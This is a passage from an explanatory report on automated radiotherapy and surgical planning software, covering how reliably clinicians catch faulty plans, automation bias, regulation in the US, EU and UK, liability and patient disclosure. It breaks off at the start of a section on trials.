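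Planning is only one of the bottlenecks, however. Aggarwal and colleagues cite an estimate that the world will need 30,000 more radiation oncologists, 22,000 more medical physicists and 80,000 more radiographers by 2035. Radiographers, the largest group, position patients and run the machines, which planning software does not do. Machines are also scarce. Court and colleagues cite a finding that only 52% of African countries had any external-beam radiotherapy, the kind delivered by a machine outside the body, and that none had enough for its population. Faster planning will not let a hospital treat more patients if its only machine already runs all day. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI Radiotherapy Planning* (2026) reports that planning technology could cut waits from weeks to days, but also lists gaps in infrastructure and the way hospitals are paid as obstacles.

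Review is a more awkward problem, because the clinics that would gain most from automated plans also have the fewest people to check them. A clinic that planned 200 prostate cases a year and matched ARCHERY's results would get about 30 plans that needed rejection or major changes, and someone would have to spot them. In NDTV's *The Machine Can Read Scans, But It Can't Read Patients*, which is mostly about software that reads scans, a radiation oncologist writes that checking every output uses up the time the product promised to save, but without checks the doctor is signing for something unverified.

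Checking a radiotherapy plan usually takes much less time than making one, so the first half of the problem is overstated for radiotherapy. In the Norwegian study described earlier, correcting the software's organ outlines took less than a third of the time needed to draw them by hand. The second half is a real worry, because Court and colleagues call the clinic's own final review vital, based on formal risk assessments of their system, and a hospital with a single overworked oncologist has nobody to offer a second opinion.

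ARCHERY's evidence also comes from hospitals with better equipment and more established practices than many others. To take part, a centre had to use modern beam-shaping techniques routinely and follow international contouring guidelines, and the study excluded centres that relied entirely on older cobalt machines. Its reviewers each had more than ten years' experience as radiation oncologists. A small clinic opening its first treatment room would have neither these established practices nor a panel of such experienced reviewers.

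The case for using automated plans in cervical cancer is already good at hospitals with a working machine, a long queue and at least one oncologist who knows the disease well. Waiting is certain to harm patients there, and the risk that the oncologist misses a bad plan is smaller. The balance is much less clear at hospitals without a competent reviewer on site, but they could share reviewers elsewhere. In the ARCHERY study, hospitals sent their plans as files to a group in Britain, which coordinated review by oncologists from several countries. For this to work in clinics, somebody would have to pay for the reviewers' time, and the reviewers would have to answer before the patient was due to start treatment.

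## How reliably do clinicians catch a faulty plan?

Clinicians miss many faulty plans. When researchers planted errors in radiotherapy plans, medical physicists typically caught about two-thirds of them, but the share caught ranged from none to more than nine in ten depending on the type of error. Reviewers also tend to stay close to a first draft made by software, even where it is wrong. Nearly all the direct evidence comes from radiotherapy.

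### What a reviewer has to do

Clinician review combines four jobs. The reviewer looks for errors, such as a spinal cord contour in the wrong place, and judges quality, because a plan with no errors may still give a salivary gland more radiation than it needs to. Someone also has to check that the plan suits the patient's wishes, such as how they weigh a dry mouth against the risk of the cancer returning. Whoever signs the plan takes responsibility for it.

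In radiotherapy, the oncologist mostly judges the contours and the balance of doses. A medical physicist then does a physics review, which includes checking that the scan, prescription and machine settings agree. Someone can do one of these jobs well and another badly. For example, an oncologist could carefully compare parotid doses without noticing that the plan uses the wrong scan. The acceptability scores in earlier sections mainly measure judgements of quality, so they are weak evidence of how many errors the same reviewers would have caught.

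### How many errors physics review finds

Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, examined three years of near misses at one institution. Physicists reviewing the plans caught 47 of the 125 errors they could have spotted, or 38%. The true rate could be lower, because an incident log leaves out errors that nobody noticed, or higher if physicists sometimes corrected mistakes without reporting them.

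Planting errors avoids this problem, because the researchers know how many there are to find. In *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans* (Gopan, Smith and colleagues, 2018), eight physicists reviewed mock patient charts containing 17 kinds of error. They caught 67% of the errors (95% confidence interval 58% to 75%). They caught 92% of the mismatches between planned and prescribed dose, but none of the plans based on the wrong CT scan. Few physicists reviewed a chart with that error, so the true detection rate could be as high as 39%.

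A physicist cannot find some errors by checking the chart. If an oncologist prescribes 66 Gy but meant 60, every document in the chart will show 66. *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document* cites an estimate that even a perfectly performed chart check would be only 60% effective.

Clinics rely on several checks. Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist*, cite a study in which physics review alone caught 63% of errors and all checks combined, including those by physicians and radiation therapists, caught 97%. If three independent checks each missed 40% of errors, about 6% would get past all three. The benefit is much smaller if the checks tend to miss the same errors.

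### Errors planted in automated plans

Nealon and colleagues also ran their own test with plans from the Radiation Planning Assistant. Eight physicists each reviewed ten automated plans, five of which contained a serious error, such as treating the wrong side. They caught 68% of the errors. Two weeks later, they reviewed ten more plans with a 90-item checklist and caught 88%. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because every physicist used the checklist second.

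Most of the physicists found the checklist too long, so the researchers cut it to 18 items and tried it on 14 trainees. This time each trainee worked either with the checklist or without it. Those with the checklist caught 70% of the errors and the others caught 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. The hardest error to catch was a target that did not receive the intended dose. Only one of the six trainees with the checklist noticed it, and none of the others did.

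Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) tested a subtler mistake in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*. They used a prototype that automatically contours and plans prostate cancer treatment after a user enters the prescription and the safety margins around the target. The hospital's standard margin around the prostate was 4 mm at the back and 6 mm elsewhere, but in four of the 20 cases the researchers entered 3 mm all round. The software then drew the target too small and planned a good dose for it, so the plans appeared to meet their goals. Measured against the correct target, the median dose reaching 98% of the prostate area fell from 59.0 Gy to 56.2 Gy, below the required 57 Gy.

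Two of the five physicists did not check margins and missed all four of these errors. The other three caught all four, but they also wrongly reported margin errors in 6, 11 and 14 of the 16 plans whose margins were correct. Objections from a reviewer who flags 14 of 16 correct plans give little information about which plans are faulty. Margins are hard to measure by eye in three dimensions, and different planning programs draw the same margin slightly differently.

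The physicists were better at catching wrong prescriptions. The paper gives an overall detection rate of 80%, although its counts for the two rounds (four of the five physicists in one and three in the other) suggest a slightly lower figure. The physicists never questioned a correct prescription.

| Study | Reviewers | Material | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopan and colleagues, 2018 | 8 physicists | Mock charts | 67% |
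| Nealon and colleagues, 2022 | 8 physicists | Automated plans | 68%, or 88% with a checklist |
| Nealon and colleagues, 2022 | 14 trainees | Automated plans | 53%, or 70% with a checklist |
| Court and colleagues, 2026 | 5 physicists | Automated plans, wrong margins only | 60%, with many false alarms |

Without a checklist, physicists did about as well on automated plans as on the mock charts. But half the plans in the checklist study were faulty, a proportion physicists rarely see in practice. According to *Simulated error training for the physics plan and chart review* (2024), from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM), a physicist may check several plans before encountering a significant problem. Staying alert for rare problems is harder, so the rates in the table may be optimistic.

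### How a proposal influences its reviewer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without enough checking. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* distinguishes following a wrong recommendation from failing to act because the machine gave no warning. A related effect, anchoring, can occur even when the reviewer does check. The reviewer sees that an outline is wrong but doesn't move it far enough.

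The best measurement of anchoring in radiotherapy comes from Essen, Germany. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, asked 13 physicians to correct outlines of bladder cancer targets. Each physician corrected the same ten cases in three sessions, starting each time from a different algorithm's outline without knowing which algorithm had drawn it. The researchers then looked at 13 places where two of the algorithms disagreed by more than 5 mm and a nearby landmark, such as bone, showed where the edge should be.

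In 89% of comparisons, the outline that started out worse was still worse after the physician corrected it. On average, 70% of the original error remained, so an edge that began 7 mm out would end about 5 mm out. The share remaining ranged from 43% for the most effective physician to 100% for the least effective. Physicians with at least two years' contouring experience left less error than beginners, but only by 12 to 13 percentage points.

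Merging the 13 physicians' outlines into a consensus did not significantly reduce the error, 62% of which remained. A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers start from the same wrong outline.

Guberina and colleagues deliberately chose places where the algorithms performed badly, so the 70% may not apply to easier borders. A physician may also reasonably leave a line alone if the scan is too blurry to show a better position. Either way, the quality of the final outline depended on the software.

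Better agreement between doctors can hide this influence. Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, had two oncologists outline the same 15 patients by hand and later correct outlines drawn by software. The oncologists' average Dice score with each other rose from 0.78 to 0.89 for the prostate. But for the prostate and rectum, the corrected outlines were generally no closer than the hand-drawn ones to a reference agreed on by three other experts.

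A larger effect appeared in breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Some of the gap is probably because the correct suggestions helped. Choosing a rating is also simpler than reviewing a plan, so the percentages do not apply directly to radiotherapy.

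Work pressure makes careful checking harder. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (Nealon, Douglas and colleagues, 2023), a radiation therapist spotted every planted error in a set of CT scans and said so aloud, but then got distracted and approved the scans.

Another worry is that people who stop making plans will lose the skill needed to judge them. Eight European radiotherapy centres named this as a major concern in *Multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow* (De Kerf, Barragan-Montero and colleagues, 2025), though they were giving their expectations and had not measured a decline. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* argues that this loss is avoidable, and suggests testing whether trainees still perform well when the software's guidance is switched off. A hospital could test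 planners in a similar way by occasionally asking them to make a plan by hand.

Reviewers can also be too suspicious. The false alarms over prostate margins are one example, and the fall in Toronto from 83% to 61% may be another. Rejecting a good plan takes up staff time and can delay treatment, and the replacement may be worse.

### Where clinics expect things to go wrong

Hospitals can look for weak points before they use a new system. In a failure mode and effects analysis, staff list everything that could go wrong and score each item from 1 to 10 for severity, for frequency, and for how hard it would be to detect. They multiply the three scores to measure risk. In the hazard-testing paper, a wrong prescription scores 9 for severity, 6 for frequency and 3 for difficulty of detection, which gives a risk score of 162.

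Nealon, Balter and colleagues (2021), in *Curbing the Errors From Automated Tools Based On An FMEA*, spent twenty 90-minute meetings on a failure mode and effects analysis of the Radiation Planning Assistant. They listed 290 possible failures, 126 of them specific to planning with the software. Automation bias, user mistakes and software errors caused the ten failures with the highest risk scores. The team acted on the 21 failures that scored above 125, for instance by removing unnecessary typing and improving training, and the average score fell from 56 to 34.

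The eight centres in De Kerf and colleagues' study rated the risks of a hypothetical workflow in which software did everything except a final review by a person. They considered the technical steps fairly safe, apart from automatic contouring. They rated manual review as one of the two riskiest steps, although it was meant to make the workflow safe.

These scores are informed guesses and can be wrong. The Houston team had rated choosing the wrong neck nodes only 2 out of 10 for difficulty of detection, so they expected reviewers to spot it easily. When Nealon and colleagues planted that error in 2023, two of the first four trainee oncologists missed it.

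### Why fewer faults may not mean fewer missed faults

The number of faulty plans that reach patients depends on both the software and its reviewers:

faulty plans that get through = number of plans × share that are faulty × share of faults that review misses

Suppose a hospital makes 1,000 plans by hand and 50 are faulty. Review catches 60% of the faulty plans, so 20 reach patients. The hospital then buys software that halves the number of faulty plans to 25. If staff come to trust the software and catch only 20% of its faulty plans, 20 still reach patients, who are no safer than before even though the software makes fewer faulty plans.

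If review had still caught 60%, only ten faulty plans would have got through. The hospital gains from the software as long as review catches more than 20% of the remaining faults. These figures are invented, and none of the studies above measured both the fault rate and the detection rate in the same clinic before and after automation. The figures also count all faults equally, although one dose to the wrong side of the neck matters more than several slightly untidy contours.

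Better software can also give reviewers an understandable reason to stop objecting, because a smaller share of their objections turn out to be justified. Suppose reviewers object to 10% of good plans by mistake. When people make the plans, reviewers raise 30 justified objections and 95 unjustified ones, so about one objection in four is justified. With the software, even if reviewers still catch 60% of faults, they raise 15 justified objections and about 98 unjustified ones, so only about one in eight is justified.

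### When reviewers disagree about a good plan

Oncologists often disagree about the quality of a plan, whereas in the examples so far, the faulty plans were already known. In the breast cancer study mentioned earlier, *Clinical evaluation of two AI models for automated breast cancer plan generation*, four specialists compared three plans for each of 20 patients, one made by hand and two by different AI models, without knowing which was which. One specialist never preferred an AI plan to the manual one, another did for a single patient, and the other two often did.

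Their written comments help explain the split. The two who often chose AI plans praised how much of the target received the full prescribed dose, while the specialist who never chose one looked at how much received 95% of it. Their preferences were opposite even though the AI plans gave the target only a slightly higher dose, by a median of about 0.3 to 0.4 Gy out of 40.

The specialists agreed much more about whether a plan was usable than about which plan they preferred. All four accepted the manual plan for 90% of patients, and the AI plans for 90% or 95%, depending on the model. Hospitals can reduce disputes over preferences by agreeing on their priorities before anyone sees a plan. Otherwise, whether a patient gets the automated plan may depend on which oncologist reviews it.

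### Groningen: several checks on every plan

The University Medical Center Groningen has combined several checks in routine care. *Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use* (Van Bruggen, Brinkman-Akker and colleagues, 2026) reports on 78 patients with throat cancer over 28 months. The software predicted a dose and turned it into a robust proton plan in about half an hour, using the methods described earlier.

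A planner then spent about two hours trying to improve the plan. The changes raised the share of patients who met the coverage goal for the areas at risk of unseen cancer from 78% to 88%. They barely affected the predicted side effects; the average estimated risk of moderate or severe dry mouth, for example, fell from 37.9% to 37.6%. Van Bruggen and colleagues conclude that many patients might do as well with the unadjusted plan.

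While adjusting the plan, the planner compared each organ's dose with an estimate from a separate knowledge-based tool, which could reveal an organ receiving more radiation than necessary. But the tool used the same contours as the network. If a parotid were outlined in the wrong place, both would use the wrong outline, and their results could still agree.

Next, an oncologist, a planner and a physicist met to review each plan slice by slice. Of all the checks, this meeting had the best chance of finding a misplaced contour or a plan that did not suit the patient. The team accepted all 78 plans, including ten that fell just short of a coverage goal. Every plan may have been good, or the team may have stopped checking carefully. The study included no planted errors, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

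For every fifth patient, 16 in all, a planner also made a plan entirely by hand for a blinded comparison. The manual plans met every goal for all 16 patients, while the software-based plans did so for 14. The software-based plans gave the parotids less radiation, an average of 15.8 Gy compared with 16.9 Gy. This kind of comparison is good at revealing a general decline in quality, which was a real possibility when the hospital upgraded its planning program halfway through, but it is poor at finding rare faults. If one plan in 20 had a serious fault, there would be a 44% chance that a sample of 16 included none of them.

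Staff planned treatment for four other patients by hand because of difficult anatomy or other problems such as dental fillings, so the perfect acceptance rate excludes some of the hardest cases. The researchers did not record how long the adjustments took. They estimated two hours, compared with one to two days for a manual plan. They did not report whether patients had fewer side effects or lived longer, and the results come from one hospital and one type of cancer.

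Van Bruggen and colleagues suggest that manual comparisons could drop to every tenth patient as trust grows. Making that change on trust alone would be a mistake, because growing trust also leads to automation bias. Manual planning also gives planners regular practice in the skill they need to review automated plans. To save time, a hospital could first shorten the two-hour adjustment, which made little difference to most patients' predicted side effects.

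### Warnings, displays and automatic checks

A warning helps only if reviewers notice it and know what to do about it. In the prostate experiment, detection did not improve when the researchers added "NonStandardMargin" to the names of targets with wrong margins, or when they added a reference outline for comparison.

Nealon and colleagues' 2023 tests showed a similar failure. The researchers deleted ten slices from the outline of a cervical cancer target, a change large enough to trigger a warning in the software's report. All the physicists in the final round of testing missed the gap. The physicists said they were not used to being responsible for contours, so the check had in effect been given to the wrong reviewers.

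Changing a form's layout worked better. The trainee oncologists who missed the wrong neck nodes had been reading a dense list. After the team redesigned the page, five new trainees caught every planted error. The test was small, but a clearer page takes reviewers no extra time.

Software can also compare every margin with the hospital's standard, without fatigue affecting the result, and fill in that standard from the start so that nobody has to type it. Cleveland Clinic introduced an automatic plan checker in 2014. Errors with the most serious potential consequences fell from 14 that year to 3 the next, and stayed at 5 or below until 2018, according to the clinic's *Automated screening reduces errors in radiation treatment planning*. Other changes at the hospital could have contributed. But Gopan and colleagues estimated in 2016 that automatic checks could have caught only 29% of the detectable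 errors in their institution's log and 64% of those in an international one.

An uncertainty display would show reviewers where to look, for example by shading the parts of a tumour outline where the network's probabilities were close to the cut-off. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* recommends requiring a physician's review whenever the software has low confidence in an outline or the target overlaps heavily with an organ. The recommendation is sensible, but none of the planted-error experiments above tested whether an uncertainty display helps people catch more errors. Reviewers may skip the unshaded areas, where the network can be confident but wrong. They may also ignore the display if it flags too much. The same review describes a widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed many cases and produced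 so many false alarms that staff grew tired of them.

For unusual patients, a simple rule may be safer than relying on a network to flag the cases it can't plan well. A clinic could require a manual plan for anyone with a metal plate or transplanted bone in the treatment area, which would cover Mrs Novak. Groningen's staff made a similar judgement when they planned difficult cases by hand. Such a rule works only for problems that someone has anticipated.

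Hospitals can also measure automation bias in their own staff. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review from outside radiotherapy, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the software's result and the final decision. Hospitals can then count how often clinicians changed a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the software's result. Outlining every tumour by hand first would use up the time that the software saves, but a hospital could do it for a sample of patients.

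### Review before and during surgery

Staff can sometimes partly correct a radiotherapy error. If they find a fault after five of Mrs Novak's 33 sessions, she has received 10 of her planned 66 Gy, and they can correct the remaining 28. A surgeon, by contrast, completes a bone cut in minutes and cannot reverse it.

Surgeons can also catch a faulty plan during the operation, because they see and feel the tissue. A surgeon who finds more tumour than expected can abandon the cutting guide, as surgeons in Groningen did for some jaw patients. This protection is weakest inside the bone, where the surgeon cannot see the cancer's edge and the laboratory cannot check a frozen sample of bone. The last good chance to review bone cuts is before the manufacturer makes the guide.

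Changing the plan gets harder as the operation goes on, because the plate and guide fit only the original plan and the patient is under anaesthetic. A guide that fits the bone perfectly may also make the plan seem more certain than the scan justifies. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that time pressure and precise-looking numbers increase the risk of automation bias in surgery.

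There is little experimental evidence on how surgeons respond to faulty plans. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, warns that surgeons may defer to AI without enough scrutiny, but it does not measure how often they do. The surgeons who tested the Heidelberg jaw planner changed most of its proposals, so they did not simply defer to it. The test could not give a detection rate because nobody had planted errors in the proposals.

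The closest experiment involved written advice on heart surgery. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes how Leon and colleagues asked surgeons to rate five language models' answers to 15 complex cases, then showed them experts' answers and let them revise their ratings. Most ratings did not change, but 7.6% went from favourable to unfavourable and 2.6% went the other way. The surgeons had more often been too generous than too harsh, because some wrong reasoning sounded plausible. Judging written advice differs from checking a cut on a three-dimensional model.

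The anchoring results from Essen suggest a simple precaution for jaw surgery. A radiologist could mark the two ends of Mrs Novak's tumour on the scan before seeing the software's outline. If the software had missed the last 4 mm in the marrow and the radiologist had not, the marks would not match the outline, and the team could resolve the difference before ordering the guide.

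## Who answers for an automated plan, and what do regulators require?

The clinician who approves an automated plan is usually the first to answer for it, although the software maker and the hospital can also be liable if the plan harms a patient. Regulators let companies sell planning software that makes mistakes, on the understanding that a professional will check its plans.

Planning software is legally a medical device when its maker intends it for treating patients, so a research program that only replans old cases is not one. In 2016 the US Congress exempted some software that advises doctors from the definition, but not software that analyses medical images.

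### Clearance in the United States

Most planning software reaches the US market through the 510(k) procedure. The maker must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The two products must have the same intended use, but their technology can differ if the differences raise no new questions about safety and effectiveness and tests show that the new product performs as well. Many makers meet these requirements without a clinical trial.

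FDA (2023) cleared the Radiation Planning Assistant this way, by comparison with version 15.6 of Eclipse, the commercial planning program that it partly runs on. MD Anderson's public summary describes two main differences. The Radiation Planning Assistant outlines anatomy with deep learning, which Eclipse 15.6 did not use. It also works from preset goals, whereas an Eclipse user adjusts the goals and reruns the plan until it is good enough. MD Anderson concludes that these differences raise no new questions. That is reasonable for the dose calculation but more doubtful for review, because someone who receives a finished plan may not know why the parotid dose is high, as a planner who had adjusted it ten times would.

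MD Anderson ran the software on scans of patients whom five sites had already treated, 86 of them for head and neck cancer, and compared the results with the original plans. It included no clinical tests. The share of plans meeting each organ's dose goals was supposed to differ by no more than 5%, which is about four patients in 86. If an organ had several goals, only one had to pass. The software met this standard for most structures. The cochlea, the hearing organ of the inner ear, was an exception, where the difference was 6% to 13%.

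The test for targets measured recall, the share of the expert's target that the software's outline covers. The software passed if recall was at least 0.7 at the 25th percentile, so it could have missed more than 30% of the target in almost a quarter of cases and still passed. The summary says that with low recall the radiation could miss part of the tumour area, but that users should check and correct the outlines. MD Anderson could therefore justify a loose test because a person would check the result. The main model for healthy organs was trained on scans from 3,288 patients, whereas the model for lymph node targets was trained on scans from 51. That may be one reason why the reviewers in Court and colleagues' later study would have used only 40% of the node targets unedited.

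Under the approved wording, users must import every contour and plan into their own planning system "for review, edit, and final dose calculation". But according to the summary, users cannot easily edit rotating-beam plans, the kind the service makes for head and neck cancer. A user who does not approve one has to delete it and make another in the usual way. Reviewers can edit the contours beforehand, but they can do little with the plan itself except accept or reject it, and rejecting it leaves the clinic with hours of work it was hoping to avoid.

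### Updating a learned model

Clearance covers the version that FDA reviewed, but a developer can retrain a model at any time. Some makers avoid this by freezing the model. Innolitics' *Contour+ (MVision AI Segmentation)*, a copy of FDA's data on one contouring product, describes its networks as locked and static.

A significant change normally needs a new submission. A shorter type of submission, the Special 510(k), covers changes to a maker's own product. Radformation used it in March 2026 for the fifth version of its contouring software, according to Innolitics' *AutoContour (RADAC V5)* (2026).

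Since December 2022, US law has also let FDA approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. For example, a company could plan to retrain its lymph node model on more patients and release the new version without returning to FDA, provided it outperformed the old one on a fixed set of scans. Extending the software to outline tumours would fall outside that plan and need a new submission. Such plans let makers correct weaknesses sooner, but a hospital that tested version 1 may later be using version 4, so it has to repeat some of its own checks after each update.

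### The European Union: what applies now and what has been postponed

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since 26 May 2021. It places software that informs treatment decisions in at least the second-lowest of its main risk classes, or a higher one if an error could lead to serious harm or an operation. Software in these classes needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that examines the maker's evidence. The Heidelberg jaw planner would need this approval before anyone could sell it in the EU.

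The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. That category includes most AI devices that need a notified body, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a guide to official advice on how the two laws apply together.

Human oversight is the most important duty for planning. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override that output or decide not to use the system. The maker must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

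Hospitals have their own duties under *Article 26*, as reproduced on the European Commission's website. They must assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

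None of these oversight duties applies to planning software yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them by a year for medical devices, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Duty | Start date |
|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | 26 May 2021 |
| Makers and hospitals support their staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, relaxed in July 2026 |
| High-risk duties for medical devices, including Articles 14 and 26 | 2 August 2028, previously 2 August 2027 |
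| High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other products already on the market before August 2028 are exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly. A hospital could therefore keep using an older planning program that doesn't have to comply with Article 14, while a newer, safer one would. Public hospitals may have to meet the 2030 deadline, depending on whether they count as public authorities.

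Article 14 may never apply directly to planning software. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk duties would then apply only if the Commission later passed a measure applying them. The July 2026 regulation moved machinery but not medical devices.

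The proposal is still before the European Parliament, whose health committee voted 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, on 3 December 2026 to remove duplicate requirements for AI devices, as Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports. The committee also wants the Commission to write rules suited to medical AI, and health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. The full Parliament is due to vote between 14 and 17 December, before negotiations with the member states' governments.

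If Article 14 does take effect, its clause on automation bias will be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the law puts responsibility mainly on makers and does not deal adequately with design and working conditions as causes of the bias. An inspector can check that the manual contains a warning, but not whether a tired oncologist remembers it. Awareness of the bias may not be enough either, since the physicians in Essen had the task of correcting software outlines and still left most of the error in place.

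### The United Kingdom: NICE's conditions for contouring

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates devices, while NICE advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which ones to use. In August 2023 NICE's draft guidance recommended nine AI contouring products for use while researchers gathered more evidence. One was ART-Plan, which Søbstad and colleagues later tested in Bergen. Some of the nine first had to pass the NHS's assessment of digital products, which includes data protection and security.

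NICE's main condition for AI contouring was that a healthcare professional review the contours. *Artificial intelligence to speed up contouring in radiotherapy treatment planning* notes that hospitals already review contours drawn by hand, and that early evidence suggested AI saved time even after review and editing. NICE published the final guidance on 27 September 2023, with a plan for collecting the missing evidence, and its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning* (2023) lists no later revision. Under the guidance, hospitals should also have a system for authorising and monitoring new devices. The guidance covers only contouring, so it does not endorse software that designs radiotherapy beams or plans jaw surgery.

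### Software built inside a hospital

Hospitals wrote several of the programs described in earlier sections, including Stanford's planning script and the Dutch liver software. The rules for such software can be lighter as long as only the hospital that wrote it uses it.

In the EU, a hospital can make a device for its own patients without going through a notified body. It still has to meet the general safety requirements, run a quality management system, and publish a declaration about the device. It must also justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs equally well, and it cannot pass the device to another organisation. The health committee's December position would allow somewhat more flexibility.

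Such software also appears to fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category for medical devices, because that category covers only products that need third-party assessment. If so, the software with the least outside scrutiny before use would also be exempt from the Act's rules on human oversight. Some leniency may be justified, since the developers work nearby and can fix a fault the same day. But they may also review the plans, and colleagues may be slow to question a program that their own department built.

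The American position is less clear. FDA exempts licensed practitioners from registering devices they make solely for their own practice, but it is debatable how far this covers a large hospital's software. The exemption clearly does not apply once the hospital shares the software. MD Anderson offers the Radiation Planning Assistant to other clinics, so FDA's records list MD Anderson as the manufacturer, and FDA reminded it in the clearance letter of a manufacturer's duties, such as reporting harm linked to the device.

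### Can the reviewer do the job the law assigns?

Regulators treat review as a safety measure, so it matters whether the reviewer can carry it out. The best argument for relying on clinicians is that the patient knows whom to ask. The oncologist who signs the plan has met the patient, could lose their licence, and can refuse a plan for reasons that no software company could know. If responsibility were spread across a company, a hospital and several staff, each might assume that another had checked. Requiring a signature also means that a hospital must have someone qualified available before it buys the software.

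The opposing argument is that clinicians who sign a plan take the blame for it without having much control. The oncologist did not choose the training data and usually cannot see it, did not decide how many plans to review, and may not be able to edit the result. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, one expert similarly complains that people treat human oversight as a cure-all and stop worrying about the AI.

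Both arguments are partly right, because some parts of the reviewer's job are much harder than others. An oncologist can fairly answer for the prescription and for the balance between treating the tumour and sparing the salivary gland. Holding the same person responsible for a margin drawn 1 mm too narrow is harder to defend, given how poorly physicists judged margins in the prostate experiment. The planted-error studies do not support regulation that relies on review to catch nearly every error.

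### Sharing the liability

In most countries, a patient can sue a clinician or hospital for negligence, meaning care below the standard of a competent colleague. A patient can also sue the maker of a defective product. FDA clearance does not automatically prevent such a suit. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed a patient's claims against the maker of a device cleared through the FDA's 510(k) process.

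A patient can fail in both of these kinds of claim. Suppose software misses the last 4 mm of Mrs Novak's tumour, her surgeon cuts too close, and the cancer returns. If a competent surgeon would not have spotted the missing 4 mm, her surgeon was not negligent. The maker can argue that the product was not defective because its instructions warned of missed tumour and required a review. Mrs Novak might receive no compensation from either. Even if she could show negligence or a defect, she would still have to prove that the cancer would not have come back anyway.

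The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, narrows the gap. It explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, courts can presume one when the patient shows that it is likely. A mistake by someone else, such as a reviewer, does not reduce the maker's liability to the patient.

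Several proposals go further. One would divide liability according to control:

- the maker would answer for faults in the model and for limits it did not disclose
- the hospital would answer for using the software on unsuitable patients, and for reviewers' training and workload
- the clinician would answer for errors that a competent reviewer could have caught in the time available

This is fair in principle, but a patient would need lawyers and experts to work out which party was at fault. Another proposal makes the hospital pay first and then recover the money from the maker under their contract. NHS hospital trusts already pay first, since patients normally claim against the trust rather than the doctor. A third proposal would compensate patients from a common fund without proof of fault, but makers would have less reason to improve their software unless their contributions rose with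 the harm it caused.

Making the hospital pay first seems the most practical option. The hospital chooses the software, decides how long reviewers get, and can bargain with the maker, which a patient cannot do. This would work less well for a small clinic that depends on a not-for-profit planning service and has little bargaining power. Clinicians should still answer for approving a plan they barely looked at, because otherwise their signature would not be a meaningful check.

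### What to tell patients

The AI Act will not require hospitals to tell patients about planning software, even in 2028. Its duty to inform people covers a list of uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, that does not include treatment planning. Ordinary consent law may still require disclosure. In Britain, since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), doctors have had to disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant.

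Texas, MD Anderson's home state, has a more specific rule. Since September 2025, practitioners have had to tell patients when they use AI to recommend a diagnosis or course of treatment. It is unclear whether the rule covers software that only designs the dose for a treatment the doctor has already chosen.

In routine cases, it is enough to tell patients in a sentence or two that software drafted the plan and that a named doctor checked it and is responsible for it. Patients aren't asked to consent to the formula that optimises their beams, and a long account of the software would distract them from what they need to know about side effects. They need to be told more when the software itself adds a risk or an uncertainty. Mrs Novak has a rebuilt jaw and a titanium plate, so if the program was trained mostly on patients without them, her oncologist should tell her so, explain what extra checks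 the team has made, and say whether a person could plan her treatment instead.

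## What trials would show that automated planning is safe and useful?

No single trial can show that automated planning is both safe and useful. Serious faults may appear only once in hundreds or thousands of plans, while measuring a benefit requires comparing similar patients treated with and without the software. Developers therefore need a series of studies, starting with ones that cannot harm anyone. Some radiotherapy software has reached randomised trials, but programs that propose a jaw repair, such as the Heidelberg planner, have been tested only on past cases.

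### From past cases to routine use

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on past cases | Whether plans look right to experts and meet their goals | How staff behave when a patient's care depends on the plan |
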